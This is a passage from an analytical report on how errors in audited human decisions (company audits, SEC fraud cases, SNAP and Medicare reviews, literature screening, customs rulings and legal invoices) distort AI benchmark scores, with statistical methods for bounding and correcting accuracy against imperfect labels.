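Outside this group, the rates can be even higher. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024. According to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Publishes Annual Report on Broker-Dealer Audits* (2026), the 2025 figure comes from 103 audits, and journal entries were among the areas with the most deficiencies.

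These percentages measure how often inspectors found audit work deficient, not how often the labels are wrong. If an auditor should have tested 25 invoices but tested only 10, inspectors would call the audit deficient even if all the company's invoices were correct. An auditor who tested all 25 could pass inspection while the ledger contained hundreds of small mistakes. Inspectors also choose most audits because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how often the firms' audits are deficient overall.

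The results by subject are a little more useful to an evaluator. Inspectors reviewed revenue work in 185 audits by the four largest firms and found deficiencies in eight, or 4%. At BDO and Grant Thornton, they found deficiencies in eight of 42, or 19%. The most common problems at those two firms were in testing estimates and in testing the data or reports that the auditors relied on. This gives an evaluator another reason to be wary of labels for estimates, although the inspectors were criticizing the auditors' evidence rather than the companies' figures.

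An evaluator cannot use the findings to remove suspect companies from an archive. The PCAOB (2026) publishes key information from its reports in machine-readable files, but the reports refer to the companies only by letters, such as "Issuer A".

Some findings may also be removed before publication. The PCAOB gives an audit firm a draft of its report, and the firm has 30 days to object before the final version is issued. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, the four largest firms' reports all had the same date in the previous cycle, but in 2026 their dates were spread over nine weeks. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but the process is secret.

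The longer record makes the low rate for 2025 look somewhat less strange. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the combined rate for the four firms as 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021, and 26% in both 2022 and 2023. The article on CLS Blue Sky Blog based its projections on the years from 2022 onward, so it started from the peak. A fall to 8% is still steep, but the 2020 rate was fairly close to that level.

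### Restatements and fraud cases

A restatement is much stronger evidence of an error than a deficient audit is, because the company withdraws figures it has published and replaces them. An evaluator could treat the replacement figures as corrected labels and test whether a model reaches them from the original records.

But companies restate their accounts only when someone finds a material error, so small mistakes in individual entries rarely lead to a restatement. The restated figures are usually totals, which may not show which entries were wrong. Restatements also don't correct reasonable estimates that later turn out to be inaccurate. If a company expected to lose $20,000 on unpaid bills and eventually lost $60,000, its original estimate was not an error as long as it made reasonable use of the information available at the time.

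Restatements can take years to appear. Enron received clean audit opinions for 1997 to 2000, then announced in November 2001 that it would restate its accounts for all four years. Anyone who collected those accounts as ground truth in the summer of 2001 would have found no warning in the audit opinions.

Researchers who predict fraud often use enforcement cases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as labels. They label a company's accounts for a given year fraudulent if the SEC brought a case over them and clean if it did not. They therefore label fraud as clean if nobody discovered it or the SEC did not pursue it.

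Suppose that 300 of 10,000 annual reports are fraudulent and the SEC brings cases over 60 of them. A perfect detector would flag all 300, but only 60 would be labeled as fraud, so its measured precision would be 20%. Another model might recognize only the kinds of fraud that the SEC pursues and flag just those 60. Its measured precision and recall would both be 100% even though it missed 240 frauds, so an evaluator relying on these labels would choose it over the perfect detector.

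A study by Bao, Ke and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Accounting Research* in 2020, shows how hard it is to work around this. They trained a machine-learning model on 28 items from companies' annual accounts, with SEC enforcement cases as labels, and reported that it predicted fraud better than two older methods. They left a two-year gap between the training and test data because frauds take time to come to light. They also ended the test period in 2008, because regulators paid less attention to accounting fraud after the financial crisis and later labels would have missed more of it.

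Frauds that lasted several years were another problem. If a company falsified its accounts from 2000 to 2004, a model trained on the earlier years might recognize the company in the later ones without having learned anything general about fraud. Bao and colleagues therefore relabeled the earlier years of such frauds as clean in the training data. This prevents the model from learning to recognize the company as a fraud, but it means training the model on labels known to be wrong.

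In 2021, the researcher Stephen Walker argued that Bao and colleagues' code had not treated all of these long-running frauds as their article described, and that the model's reported advantage depended on this. Bao and colleagues disputed the criticism, and the journal published an erratum in 2022. Each test year had so few confirmed frauds that labeling a handful of companies differently could noticeably change the results.

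Enforcement cases are still useful for measuring how many known frauds a model finds. To measure precision, somebody would have to investigate the companies that the model flagged but the SEC never charged, and outsiders rarely have access to those companies' books.

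## Which other fields already check their own decisions?

Some government programs draw a random sample of their own decisions and make each one again. The IRS's random audits work this way, but the returns are confidential. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which helps low-income Americans buy food, releases anonymized data on the individual cases it has checked.

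### Random samples of government decisions

A state caseworker decides whether a household qualifies for SNAP and how much it should receive each month. State quality-control reviewers then check a random sample of these decisions. According to *SNAP Quality Control*, a guide from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), the reviewers interview the households and verify their circumstances using various sources. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA rechecks about half of them.

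The reviewers can therefore find income that the household never reported, which a model could not detect from the caseworker's file alone.

USDA (2026) put the SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 at 10.62% of benefit dollars, or $10.1 billion in overpayments and underpayments combined. The share of cases with errors can be much higher. *Is SNAP Screener Accurate?* (Molin, 2025) reports that 30.22% of the cases in the 2024 data were wrong by more than $10. The official rate also ignores errors below a threshold, which Congress set at $37 in 2014 and which changes each year. If an evaluator used the caseworkers' original decisions as labels and assumed that about 10% were wrong, the actual share could be about three times as high.

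Random selection makes the reviewers' answers much more useful than answers from audits that begin with a complaint. Households have a reason to complain only when they receive too little. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 cases are wrong, with 70 overpayments and 30 underpayments, and that 20 of the underpaid households appeal successfully. On an archive of those 20 appeals, a model that always recommended a higher benefit would get the direction right every time, although it would be wrong about 970 of the 1,000 households. A random sample would also include correct decisions, which an evaluator needs to measure how often a model reports errors that don't exist.

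Molin used the 2023 data to test a benefit calculator. He left out households with missing data or details that were hard to match to the calculator, leaving 37,009 of 43,776. The calculator came within $2 of the recorded benefit for 98.64% of these households and within $9 for all but ten. These figures slightly overstate its accuracy because Molin corrected some of its values, such as utility allowances, using the same data. The test also covers only calculation. The public data give a household's income as a number, without the pay stubs, so they can't be used to test whether a model can read a case file.

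*SNAP scenarios* is a set of 500 questions for testing AI systems, generated from templates according to how often each type of error occurs in the quality-control data.

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled Americans, pays most claims without anyone reading the patient's record. Each year, contractors for the agency that runs it draw a random sample of tens of thousands of claims, request the records and decide whether each payment followed the rules. For fiscal years 2019 to 2024, the agency estimated that 6% to 8% of payments in the traditional program were improper.

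Many of these payments are improper because the paperwork is incomplete, not because the patient didn't need the treatment. A claim can fail because a signature is missing or the hospital never sent the record. An evaluator who wants to test a model's medical judgment should separate these claims from the ones that reviewers rejected on medical grounds.

### Reviewers with a reason to find no errors

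USDA used to pay bonuses to the states with the lowest or most improved SNAP error rates, and it could penalize states with high ones. The state agencies that stood to gain or lose money also employed the reviewers who measured the errors. In 2015, the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that in all eight states whose quality control it examined, consultants or review committees had helped to reduce or eliminate errors that reviewers had already found, instead of reporting them.

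One method was to keep investigating a case only if it contained an error. If pay checks showed that a household had received too much in benefits, the reviewer could request earlier pay checks in the hope that averaging over a longer period would lower its calculated income. This reduced the error in one case from $91 to $74. Reviewers also looked for unreported expenses, such as prescription costs, to offset the error. The expenses may have been real, but reviewers did not search as hard in cases that looked correct, where more searching might have revealed errors. The Redgrave expert's second look at his answers was similarly one-sided.

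One state sent 53 error cases to a committee, which reduced or removed the error in 16 of them. This lowered the state's reported error rate from 3.45% to 2.91%. In seven states that hired consultants, the rate fell by an average of 55% from the year before to the year after. Wisconsin's rate fell from 7.38% to 1.11%.

The USDA agency that runs SNAP objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes. The inspector general replied that there was no evidence training or better computer systems explained such sudden drops. States may have hired consultants after unusually bad years, in which case some improvement would have happened anyway. But the average fall was still 52% after adjusting for changes in the national rate, and some states later admitted to biasing their reviews.

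The federal re-review should have caught this. In fiscal 2011, federal reviewers disagreed with the states on only 129 of 20,022 cases, or 0.6%. The inspector general examined a random sample of 60 cases and concluded that federal reviewers had not properly reviewed 27. In ten, they had accepted a state finding that was wrong. One state put a woman's income at $1,751 a month, although the documents it sent showed that her uncle also gave her $350 to $500 a month.

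Federal reviewers generally saw only what the states sent them. A supervisor said that managers in her region expected staff to accept the state's finding unless something in the file proved it wrong. An evaluator who knew only that the two sets of reviewers agreed on 99.4% of cases would have thought the labels were excellent. Ten wrong findings in 60 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, but it suggests a rate many times higher than 0.6%.

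The procedure for settling disagreements can also favor the states. Under the eCFR's *Federal monitoring* rule, a state can take a federal finding it disagrees with to an arbitrator who was not involved in the review. A state has little reason to do this when the federal reviewer has missed an error, so arbitration is more likely to remove recorded errors than to add new ones.

In 2017, Virginia's social services agency agreed to pay about $7.1 million to settle allegations of false claims. According to the Department of Justice, the agency admitted hiring Julie Osnes Consulting to train reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find decisions correct. Wisconsin settled for nearly $7 million the same year. The state admitted asking households leading questions and withholding verifying information from USDA, among other practices, according to the Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department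 of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*. Agri-Pulse, a farm-policy news outlet, reported that the consultant's pay in Wisconsin depended on the state winning a bonus.

Wisconsin also admitted discouraging households from cooperating so that it could leave cases with errors out of the review. This is especially harmful to an evaluator because the remaining cases are no longer a random sample, and checking their labels would not reveal the problem.

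The Department of Justice's *Tennessee Department of Human Services Agrees to Pay $6.8 Million* describes the investigation's ninth settlement, reached in 2021. By then, eight state agencies and the consultant had settled, and the government had recovered over $67 million. The Tennessee settlement resolved allegations without a finding of liability.

USDA found data problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, according to its *SNAP Payment Error Rates*, and published no national error rate for fiscal 2015 or 2016. The rate was 3.66% for 2014 and 6.3% for 2017, after USDA had revised its procedures. FERN's *USDA says SNAP error rate is higher than previously reported* says the department attributed the increase to better measurement. If USDA was right, the earlier reviews missed roughly two-fifths of the errors by value. An evaluator should avoid labels from before 2017.

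States now have much more money at stake. Those with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of their SNAP benefits. In most cases the payments start in October 2027, and the fiscal 2025 error rates are the first that can count. A state with an error rate that high that distributes $2 billion a year would owe at least $100 million. By comparison, the inspector general found that Texas had received a bonus of $6.2 million after hiring a consultant.

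A state's bill will also depend partly on luck. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* says states sample an average of about 1,000 cases a year. If 10% of a state's cases are wrong, a sample of that size could easily show 8% or 12%. *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026) found that chance alone will make states' payments vary considerably from year to year. USDA limits how closely quality-control staff can work with the staff who set SNAP policy, but states still have an interest in a low error rate. An evaluator using new SNAP data should look for signs that federal reviewers have independently checked the states' answers.

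### Screening studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find all the research on a question. Reviewers search databases, read the title and abstract of each result, and decide whether to keep the paper for closer reading. Often, two people make this decision independently for every paper and then discuss any disagreements. Neither has an obvious financial interest in keeping or rejecting a particular paper.

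*Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compares researchers' screening decisions with those of language models on 1,044 papers from six software engineering reviews. Agreement between the models and the researchers ranged from a kappa of 0.52 to 0.77. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, which are far behind the best current models, so the reasons for disagreement are more useful than the scores.

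The highest kappa, 0.77, depended on how the researchers combined the models' answers. In most of the reviews, they counted a paper as included if any model included it. But in a search for studies conducted in the software industry, Gemini accepted almost any claim of relevance to industry, so they required all three models to agree. Using two models and the original rule would have given a kappa of 0.13. Mäntylä and colleagues explain the change openly, but they chose the new rule after seeing a model fail, so agreement would probably be lower on a new review.

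Another kappa does not fit the published counts. In a review of generative AI in education, the researchers included 8 of 100 papers and the models included 23. Even if the models found all 8, they and the researchers would agree on only 85 papers. The agreement expected by chance is 0.08 × 0.23 + 0.92 × 0.77 ≈ 0.727, so the highest possible kappa is

κ = (0.85 − 0.727) / (1 − 0.727) ≈ 0.45

The reported figure is 0.71. The true range of agreement across the six reviews may therefore extend below 0.52.

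Some disagreements arose because the researchers were deliberately lenient. In a review of how experts estimate the effort software projects need, they kept a paper whose title and abstract never mentioned expert judgment, because rejecting it might have lost a relevant study. A model rejected it. Keeping a paper meant only that it was worth a closer look, and an evaluator would have to explain this to the model.

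Other disagreements were about definitions. A model did not count Volvo Trucks as part of the software industry, but the researcher counted any company that develops software. Mäntylä and colleagues attributed only 5 of 108 disagreements to human error. But they were judging their own decisions, and in two of the reviews a single researcher had supplied the labels, so there may be more human errors than that.

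### Customs rulings

Importers have to declare a tariff code for each product, and the code determines the duty. If they are unsure of the code, they can ask US Customs and Border Protection for a binding ruling. The agency publishes its rulings in a searchable database, usually with a description of the product and the reasons for the code. A model could choose a code from the description, and an evaluator could compare its answer and reasoning with the ruling.

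Importers tend to request these rulings when the classification is difficult or a lot of money depends on it, so a model's score on them would be a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary shipments. The agency's headquarters can modify or revoke a ruling, and an importer can challenge a classification in court, but neither process measures how often rulings are wrong. An unchallenged ruling may be correct, or it may be wrong but not worth a lawsuit.

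Courts sometimes reject the customs agency's classification. In 2003, the US Court of International Trade decided that X-Men action figures were toys, not dolls, because the tariff schedule limited dolls to figures representing human beings. An evaluator who used the agency's earlier classification would have marked the court's answer wrong. Tariff codes also change, so each label needs a date and the version of the schedule that applied.

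### Legal invoices

Companies often give their outside lawyers billing guidelines, which may limit expenses or forbid charging for clerical work. Someone at the company, or a specialist it hires, reads the lawyers' invoices and disputes charges that break the rules. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and several groups of people on 50 invoices containing 492 charges. Some invoices came from real clients, and others were synthetic.

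The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, had an F1 score of 81% at identifying charges to dispute. The next best model scored 64%. Experienced lawyers scored 43%, the highest of any human group. On whether to approve or dispute an entire invoice, the best models scored 92% and the experienced lawyers 72%.

A panel of nine experienced invoice reviewers set the correct answers. The researchers work for Onit, which sells software for managing legal work and would benefit from evidence that AI can replace human reviewers. They also refined the prompts for each model to improve accuracy, while the human reviewers could not revise their answers. If they refined the prompts on the same 50 invoices, the models' scores are too high.

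The panel's answers are also less certain than they may appear. Whitehouse and colleagues report strong agreement on which charges to dispute, based on a Cronbach's alpha of 0.832. Alpha measures how consistent the panel is as a group, and adding more people tends to raise it. For k people whose answers have an average correlation of r with one another, it is approximately

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

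With nine panelists, an alpha of 0.832 implies an average correlation between panelists of only about 0.35. The panel's combined answer could be fairly stable even though any two members often disagreed. Scoring each panelist against the consensus of the other eight would show how much of the lawyers' low score reflects poor work rather than ordinary disagreement among experts.

The panelists agreed even less on why a charge should be disputed, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.331. An evaluator could reasonably use their decisions to test whether a model flags the right charges, but should be much more careful about marking the model's reasons as wrong.

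Written guidelines don't settle every case. When the human reviewers could consider practical matters, such as the company's relationship with the law firm, their average agreement with the panel rose from 72% to 78%. In ordinary work, the person checking an invoice usually represents the company that has to pay it, so an archive of disputed charges could reflect what the company hoped to save and what the law firm would concede, as well as what the guidelines required.

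### Nine fields compared

The table compares these five fields with the four discussed earlier. The disagreement figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the fields.

| Field | Unit of decision | Share checked | Independence of the checker | Typical disagreement or error | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns | A return or one of its lines | IRS examines well under 1% a year | Government examiner, separate from the preparer | 60% of paid preparers' returns had an error affecting tax (2006–2009) | Returns confidential |
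| Medical registries | One answer about one patient | Usually a small sample; 6.9% in the Scottish study | A colleague or an outside reader | From 0.4% for sex to 32% for the full tumor site code in Scotland | Charts confidential |
| Legal document review | One document | Samples that vary by case | Usually the same legal team | Overlap of 16% to 32% between reviewers in the Verizon and Redgrave studies | Mostly confidential; some archives public |
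| Company accounts | The financial statements as a whole | Listed companies every year, but only some entries | Outside auditor, whom the company pays | No error rate for individual entries | Statements public, ledgers confidential |
| Food assistance | One household's monthly benefit | About 50,000 cases a year, half of them reviewed again | State reviewers with an interest in the result, then federal reviewers | 10.62% of benefits by value (fiscal 2025) | Anonymized data public, case files confidential |
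| Medicare | One claim | Random sample of tens of thousands a year | Contractor for the agency that pays | 6% to 8% of payments (fiscal 2019–2024) | Summary results public, patient records confidential |
| Systematic reviews | One title and abstract | Often every paper | A colleague on the same review | Reported kappas of 0.52 to 0.77 between models and researchers | Abstracts mostly public; decisions sometimes published |
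| Customs rulings | One product | No regular sample | Agency headquarters, or a court if someone sues | No measured rate | Rulings public |
| Legal invoices | One charge or one invoice | Varies by company | Usually works for the company paying the bill | Kappa of 0.331 among experts on reasons for dispute | Confidential |

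## How far do disagreement and auditor error distort a score?

If a model disagrees with an archive's labels on 6% of items, and 5% of the labels are wrong, the model's true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 11%. An evaluator can narrow this range only by learning, or assuming, how often the model and the labels are wrong about the same items.

### The basic bound

In 1,000 such items, the model disagrees with 60 labels, and 50 labels are wrong. In the best case, all 50 wrong labels are among the 60 disagreements and the model answered those 50 items correctly, so it made only 10 mistakes. In the worst case, it repeated all 50 wrong labels and was also wrong on all 60 disagreements, so it made 110 mistakes.

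For a disagreement rate d and a label error rate l, the model's true error rate e must satisfy

|d − l| ≤ e ≤ d + l

The upper limit holds because a model can be wrong only where it differs from the label or where the label is wrong, and those items make up at most d + l of the total. By the same reasoning, d can't exceed e + l, and l can't exceed e + d, which gives the lower limit. Both limits hold for any number of answer options, provided each item has one true answer and the grader requires an exact match. If the grader allows a $5 difference, the model's answer could be $5 above the label and the label $5 above the truth, which would put the model $10 off.

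A model can also match the labels too well. The second reader in Scotland disagreed with 14.5% of the cancer registry's codes for tumor type. If the second reader was always right, only 85.5% of the registry's codes were correct, so a model that matched 90% of them would have to repeat the registry's mistakes on at least 4.5% of cases.

Evaluators rarely know the exact label error rate, but they can use an overestimate. *A Framework for Cluster and Classifier Evaluation* (2021) derives similar bounds on accuracy, precision and recall that hold if the evaluator assumes at least as many label errors as there really are. Overestimating the errors makes the bounds wider.

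Comparing two models can be even less reliable. Suppose one model repeats all 50 wrong labels and the other answers all 50 items correctly. The first gains five percentage points from those items and the second gains none, the reverse of what they should get. A model could therefore score nearly 10 points higher than another without being better. Label errors rarely help one model so much more than another, which helps explain why Voorhees's search systems kept nearly the same order under different assessors.

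### If the errors are independent

The simplest assumption is that the model is no more likely to be wrong on an item with a wrong label than on any other item. On a yes-or-no question, the model then matches the label if both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a and the labels' accuracy is q, its measured accuracy is

A = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

On a task with two options, a model that is 99% accurate scores 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 94.1% against labels that are 95% accurate. A perfect model would score 95%. With more than two options, the second term is smaller because the model and the label can both be wrong and still differ.

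An evaluator who knows q can solve for the true accuracy:

a = (A + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

Correcting a score for label error sometimes gives an impossible answer. A model that scores 97% against labels thought to be 95% accurate would have a true accuracy of 102%. Unless the result is due to chance in a small sample, either the labels are more accurate than the evaluator thought or the model makes some of the same errors as the labels.

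If q is uncertain, the evaluator can try several values. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* did this for software that detects strokes on head scans. Like an archive that keeps only final answers, the researchers had kept the two radiologists' consensus but not their separate readings, so they couldn't measure how often the two disagreed. They recalculated the software's accuracy assuming that the consensus caught 95%, 97% or 99% of strokes, and also varied how often it correctly ruled out a stroke. They then drew 50,000 random combinations of these rates, discarded any that implied a negative number of patients, and reported how many combinations remained.

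Label errors can distort measured recall much more than accuracy when positives are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 documents are responsive, and that reviewers find them all but also wrongly accept 2% of the other 950. Their labels are 98% accurate but include 19 false positives. A perfect model would find only 50 of the 69 documents labeled responsive, so its measured recall would be 72%. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) cites a similar hypothetical case in which a medical test's true recall is 98% but its apparent recall is 67.1%.

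*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* offers a correction based on kappa, a measure of agreement between expert readers, and finds that uncorrected figures for a medical test are too low. But kappa can't reveal mistakes the experts share.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect classifier gets the highest expected score against imperfect labels if label errors depend only on the true answer and the correct label is always the most likely one. But in audited work, label errors also depend on how hard the item is. For example, a faded receipt or a contradictory chart can mislead both the preparer and the model.

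### When the model repeats the labels' mistakes

A wrong label adds a point to a model's score if the model repeats the error and removes one if the model answers correctly. The score is therefore too high if the model repeats more wrong labels than it corrects, and too low if it repeats fewer. On yes-or-no questions, the score is too high if the model repeats more than half of the wrong labels.

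Wrong labels can raise some models' scores and lower others'. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find probable label errors in seven benchmarks. Some of the models were reward models, which developers train to judge other models' responses. On tests of this skill, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Correcting those labels would lower its score and probably raise most of the others'. Its developers may have accidentally trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but Land and Bikel can't tell which from its answers.

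In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference strongly biased the difference between two tests only if one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same problem may arise when an evaluator uses an accounting firm's archive to compare a general-purpose model with a vendor's system trained on that firm's past returns, because the vendor's system may have learned the firm's errors.

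Labels written by a model can also distort a score. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck bones on 76 medical images. Its overlap score was 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against a second model's outlines. The first model's outlines were the same in both comparisons, but the two models had learned partly from the same expert labels and made similar mistakes. An evaluator who uses a model to fill gaps in an archive should expect those labels to inflate the scores of models similar to the one that wrote them.

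### Re-reviewing only the disagreements

Evaluators often try to correct a score by having an expert recheck each item on which the model and the label disagree. This leaves in place any errors that the model and the label share. Suppose that in 1,000 items the model makes 60 errors and the labels contain 50, with both giving the same wrong answer on 10 items. Even an expert who is always right would miss those 10, because the recheck covers only disagreements.

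| Model | Label | Items | Counted correct at first | Counted correct after re-review | Truly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 900 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 910 (91%) | 950 (95%) | 940 (94%) |

The repaired score counts errors shared by the model and the auditor as correct answers, so it is too high by the number of those errors. The panel that settled disagreements between Llama and hospital staff on stroke reports would also have missed any errors that Llama and the staff shared.

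Medical statisticians call the practice discrepant resolution, and the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, rejects it. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test then shows that the new test was right on eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests were wrong on seven of the patients they agreed on, so the new test was right on only 212, or 96.4%.

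The repair brought the score closer to the truth in the first example and moved it further away in the second. Hawkins and colleagues likewise argue that either the raw or the repaired recall figure may be the better one, depending on how the errors overlap. The evaluator can't know which is better without looking at the agreements.

Re-reviewing disagreements can only raise the score, whoever does it. The FDA notes that flipping a coin would also improve apparent agreement. In the example of 1,000 items, coin flips would settle about 45 of the 90 disagreements in the model's favor and produce a score of about 95.5%, higher than the expert's 95%.

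The solution is to re-review a random sample of the agreements too. Suppose the expert checks 182 of the 910, or one in five. On average, the sample will contain two of the ten shared errors. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of ten, and subtracting these from the repaired 950 gives the correct 940. A sample of this size could easily contain none of the shared errors (the chance is about one in nine) or four, so the estimated score might be anywhere from 93% to 95%. But the estimate is right on average, unlike the ordinary repair.

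Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to calculate the margin of error for this design. In their invented example, a laboratory sorts 3,000 specimens into four groups by their results on two tests, then applies a definitive test to 200 from each group. The estimated recall of the new test is 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 percentage points, compared with an apparent 90%. Getting the same precision without the first two tests would take about 1,450 definitive tests instead of 800.

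An evaluator who only wants to know which of two models is more accurate can re-review just the items on which their answers differ, including those where neither answer matches the label. When both models give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the item can't affect the difference in their accuracy.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used this reasoning to compare two AI judges, JEV and GPT-6. The human reviewers didn't see the benchmark's label or either judge's answer, and the researchers mixed in control items. On one test, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 of the judges' 69 disagreements and with JEV on one. The researchers also recalculated each judge's accuracy with the corrected labels. They rightly call the result a sensitivity analysis rather than a new accuracy, because they had corrected labels only among the re-reviewed items.

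### Disagreement that is not error

The bound and the formulas assume that every item has one true answer. An estimate of unpaid customer debts doesn't have one, and the dinner with a client who is also a friend may not either. If two competent reviewers disagree about such an item, counting one of them as wrong inflates the label error rate, and a second review won't settle who was right.

Sometimes the disagreement comes from an unstated rule. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a biology question that asked for a comparison of gene activity in patients and healthy people. The official solution adjusted for sex, though the question never mentioned it. A model that did not adjust would be marked wrong for following the instructions. The evaluator can repair an item like this by adding the rule to the question, just as a registry's manual specifies which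 date abstractors should use.

If no rule determines the answer, the evaluator can accept a range, as with the unpaid debts. Whoever sets the range has to do so before seeing the models' answers, because it would otherwise be easy to stretch it to include a favored model's figure.

Another approach is to score the model against the distribution of reviewers' answers. If seven of ten tax accountants would deduct the dinner, a model that deducts it could get 0.7 of a point and a model that doesn't could get 0.3. Neither answer can get more than 0.7, so the evaluator should report the highest possible score along with the model's.

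The evaluator could instead ask for the probability that an accountant would deduct the expense, then average the squared difference from each accountant's answer, with 1 for deducting and 0 for not. If 70% of accountants deduct it, a model that answers 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while one that answers 100% scores 0.30. Lower is better, so the model does best by reporting the real split. This measures how well the model predicts accountants' answers, which might be wrong if the accountants are all following the same outdated advice.

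Both kinds of scoring need several independent answers to each item, but an archive normally has only one. Even double review gives only two. If the two accountants disagree, the profession might be evenly split, or nine in ten might agree with one of them.

Dropping the disputed items is simpler, but the score then covers only the questions people agree on, which are usually the easy ones.

### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

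Statisticians have several methods for estimating accuracy when some or all of the true answers are unknown, and each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing answers.

The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, needs several people or models to answer the same items. It starts with a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake and uses these rates to revise the answers, giving more weight to the better raters. It repeats these two steps until the results stop changing. The method assumes that, once the true answer is known, raters' mistakes are independent of each other. Under that assumption, agreement among raters is strong evidence that they are right. If the raters who agree share a misconception, the method will assign high confidence to the wrong answer and treat the rater who disagrees as a poor one.

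Language models often share misconceptions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models judge the same items and estimated that together they gave as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independence would predict fewer than one. Faulty answer keys are probably not the main reason models look wrong together, though they could contribute. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that their errors were strongly correlated. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect labels changed the models' average error by only 5.3%.

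Running one model repeatedly doesn't produce independent judgments. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected repeated judgments from seven models on 250 items and found strong correlations in every setting it examined. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) drops the assumption of independence altogether, because models share training data and methods. As a result, it can give only a range for each rate.

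The Hui–Walter method, from 1980, needs only two raters but also two populations. Two yes-or-no raters can produce four combinations of answers, whose shares add up to 100%, so one population gives three independent figures. That is too few for the five unknowns: the share of cases that are truly positive, and each rater's false-positive and false-negative rates. A second population with a different share of positives adds three figures but only one unknown, that share. The evaluator can then solve six equations for six unknowns, as long as the raters do better than chance.

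*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies this method to machine-learning classifiers. An evaluator could use it to compare a registry's answers with a model's at two hospitals, one with many cancer recurrences and one with few. The registry and the model must make independent errors, and each must have the same error rates at both hospitals. The second assumption fails if one hospital's notes are clearer. The six figures are just enough to find the six unknowns, so they can't also be used to test either assumption.

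Both methods are latent-class models, which treat the true answer as a hidden category. The FDA warns that different latent-class models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of accuracy, and it recommends reporting results under several assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues consider independence "highly questionable" in most comparisons of medical tests.

An evaluator can make independence more plausible by choosing different kinds of raters. The method in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) needs at least three independent groups of raters, but raters within a group can share errors. The paper suggests using models from different families and adding people who haven't seen the other answers, even if they are less accurate than the models. In an accounting firm, the preparer and the reviewer would belong in one group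 because the reviewer sees the preparer's work. An outside accountant could form a second group and a model a third, unless the model had learned from the firm's returns.

The Begg–Greenes correction applies when the truth is known for only some items and those items were not chosen at random. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 tax returns for errors. Examiners check 80 of the flagged returns and find errors in 60, then check 90 of the other 900 and find errors in nine. Among the checked returns, the model caught 60 of 69 errors, a recall of 87%. But the examiners checked most of the flagged returns and only a tenth of the rest. If the unchecked returns in each group resemble the checked ones, there are about 75 errors among the flagged returns and 90 among the others, so the model's recall is 75/165, or 45%.

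The correction assumes that the choice of items to check depended only on recorded facts, here whether the model had flagged the return. If the examiners picked the 90 unflagged returns because something about them looked odd, the estimate of 90 missed errors is too high. The correction also can't estimate errors in a group that nobody checked. Re-reviewing a random sample of agreements avoids the first problem because the evaluator decides how to draw the sample.

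Prediction-powered inference combines many automatic grades with a smaller set of human grades. Suppose an automatic grader marks 90% of 10,000 responses correct. Experts regrade a random 500 and find that the grader marked 25 incorrect responses as correct and five correct responses as incorrect. It therefore overstated accuracy by 20/500, or four percentage points, and the corrected figure is 86%. The margin of error is about 2.2 points, compared with three points using only the 500 human grades. The improvement is larger when the automatic grader makes fewer mistakes.

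This method assumes that the 500 responses are a random sample of the 10,000 and that the experts are right. If the experts regrade by comparing responses with an archive's labels, errors in the labels remain in the corrected score. The correction may also not carry over from one model to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because an automatic grader may misjudge different models at different rates. A grader that favors long responses would need a larger correction for a wordy model, so the experts should regrade a sample from each model.

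### Scoring above human agreement

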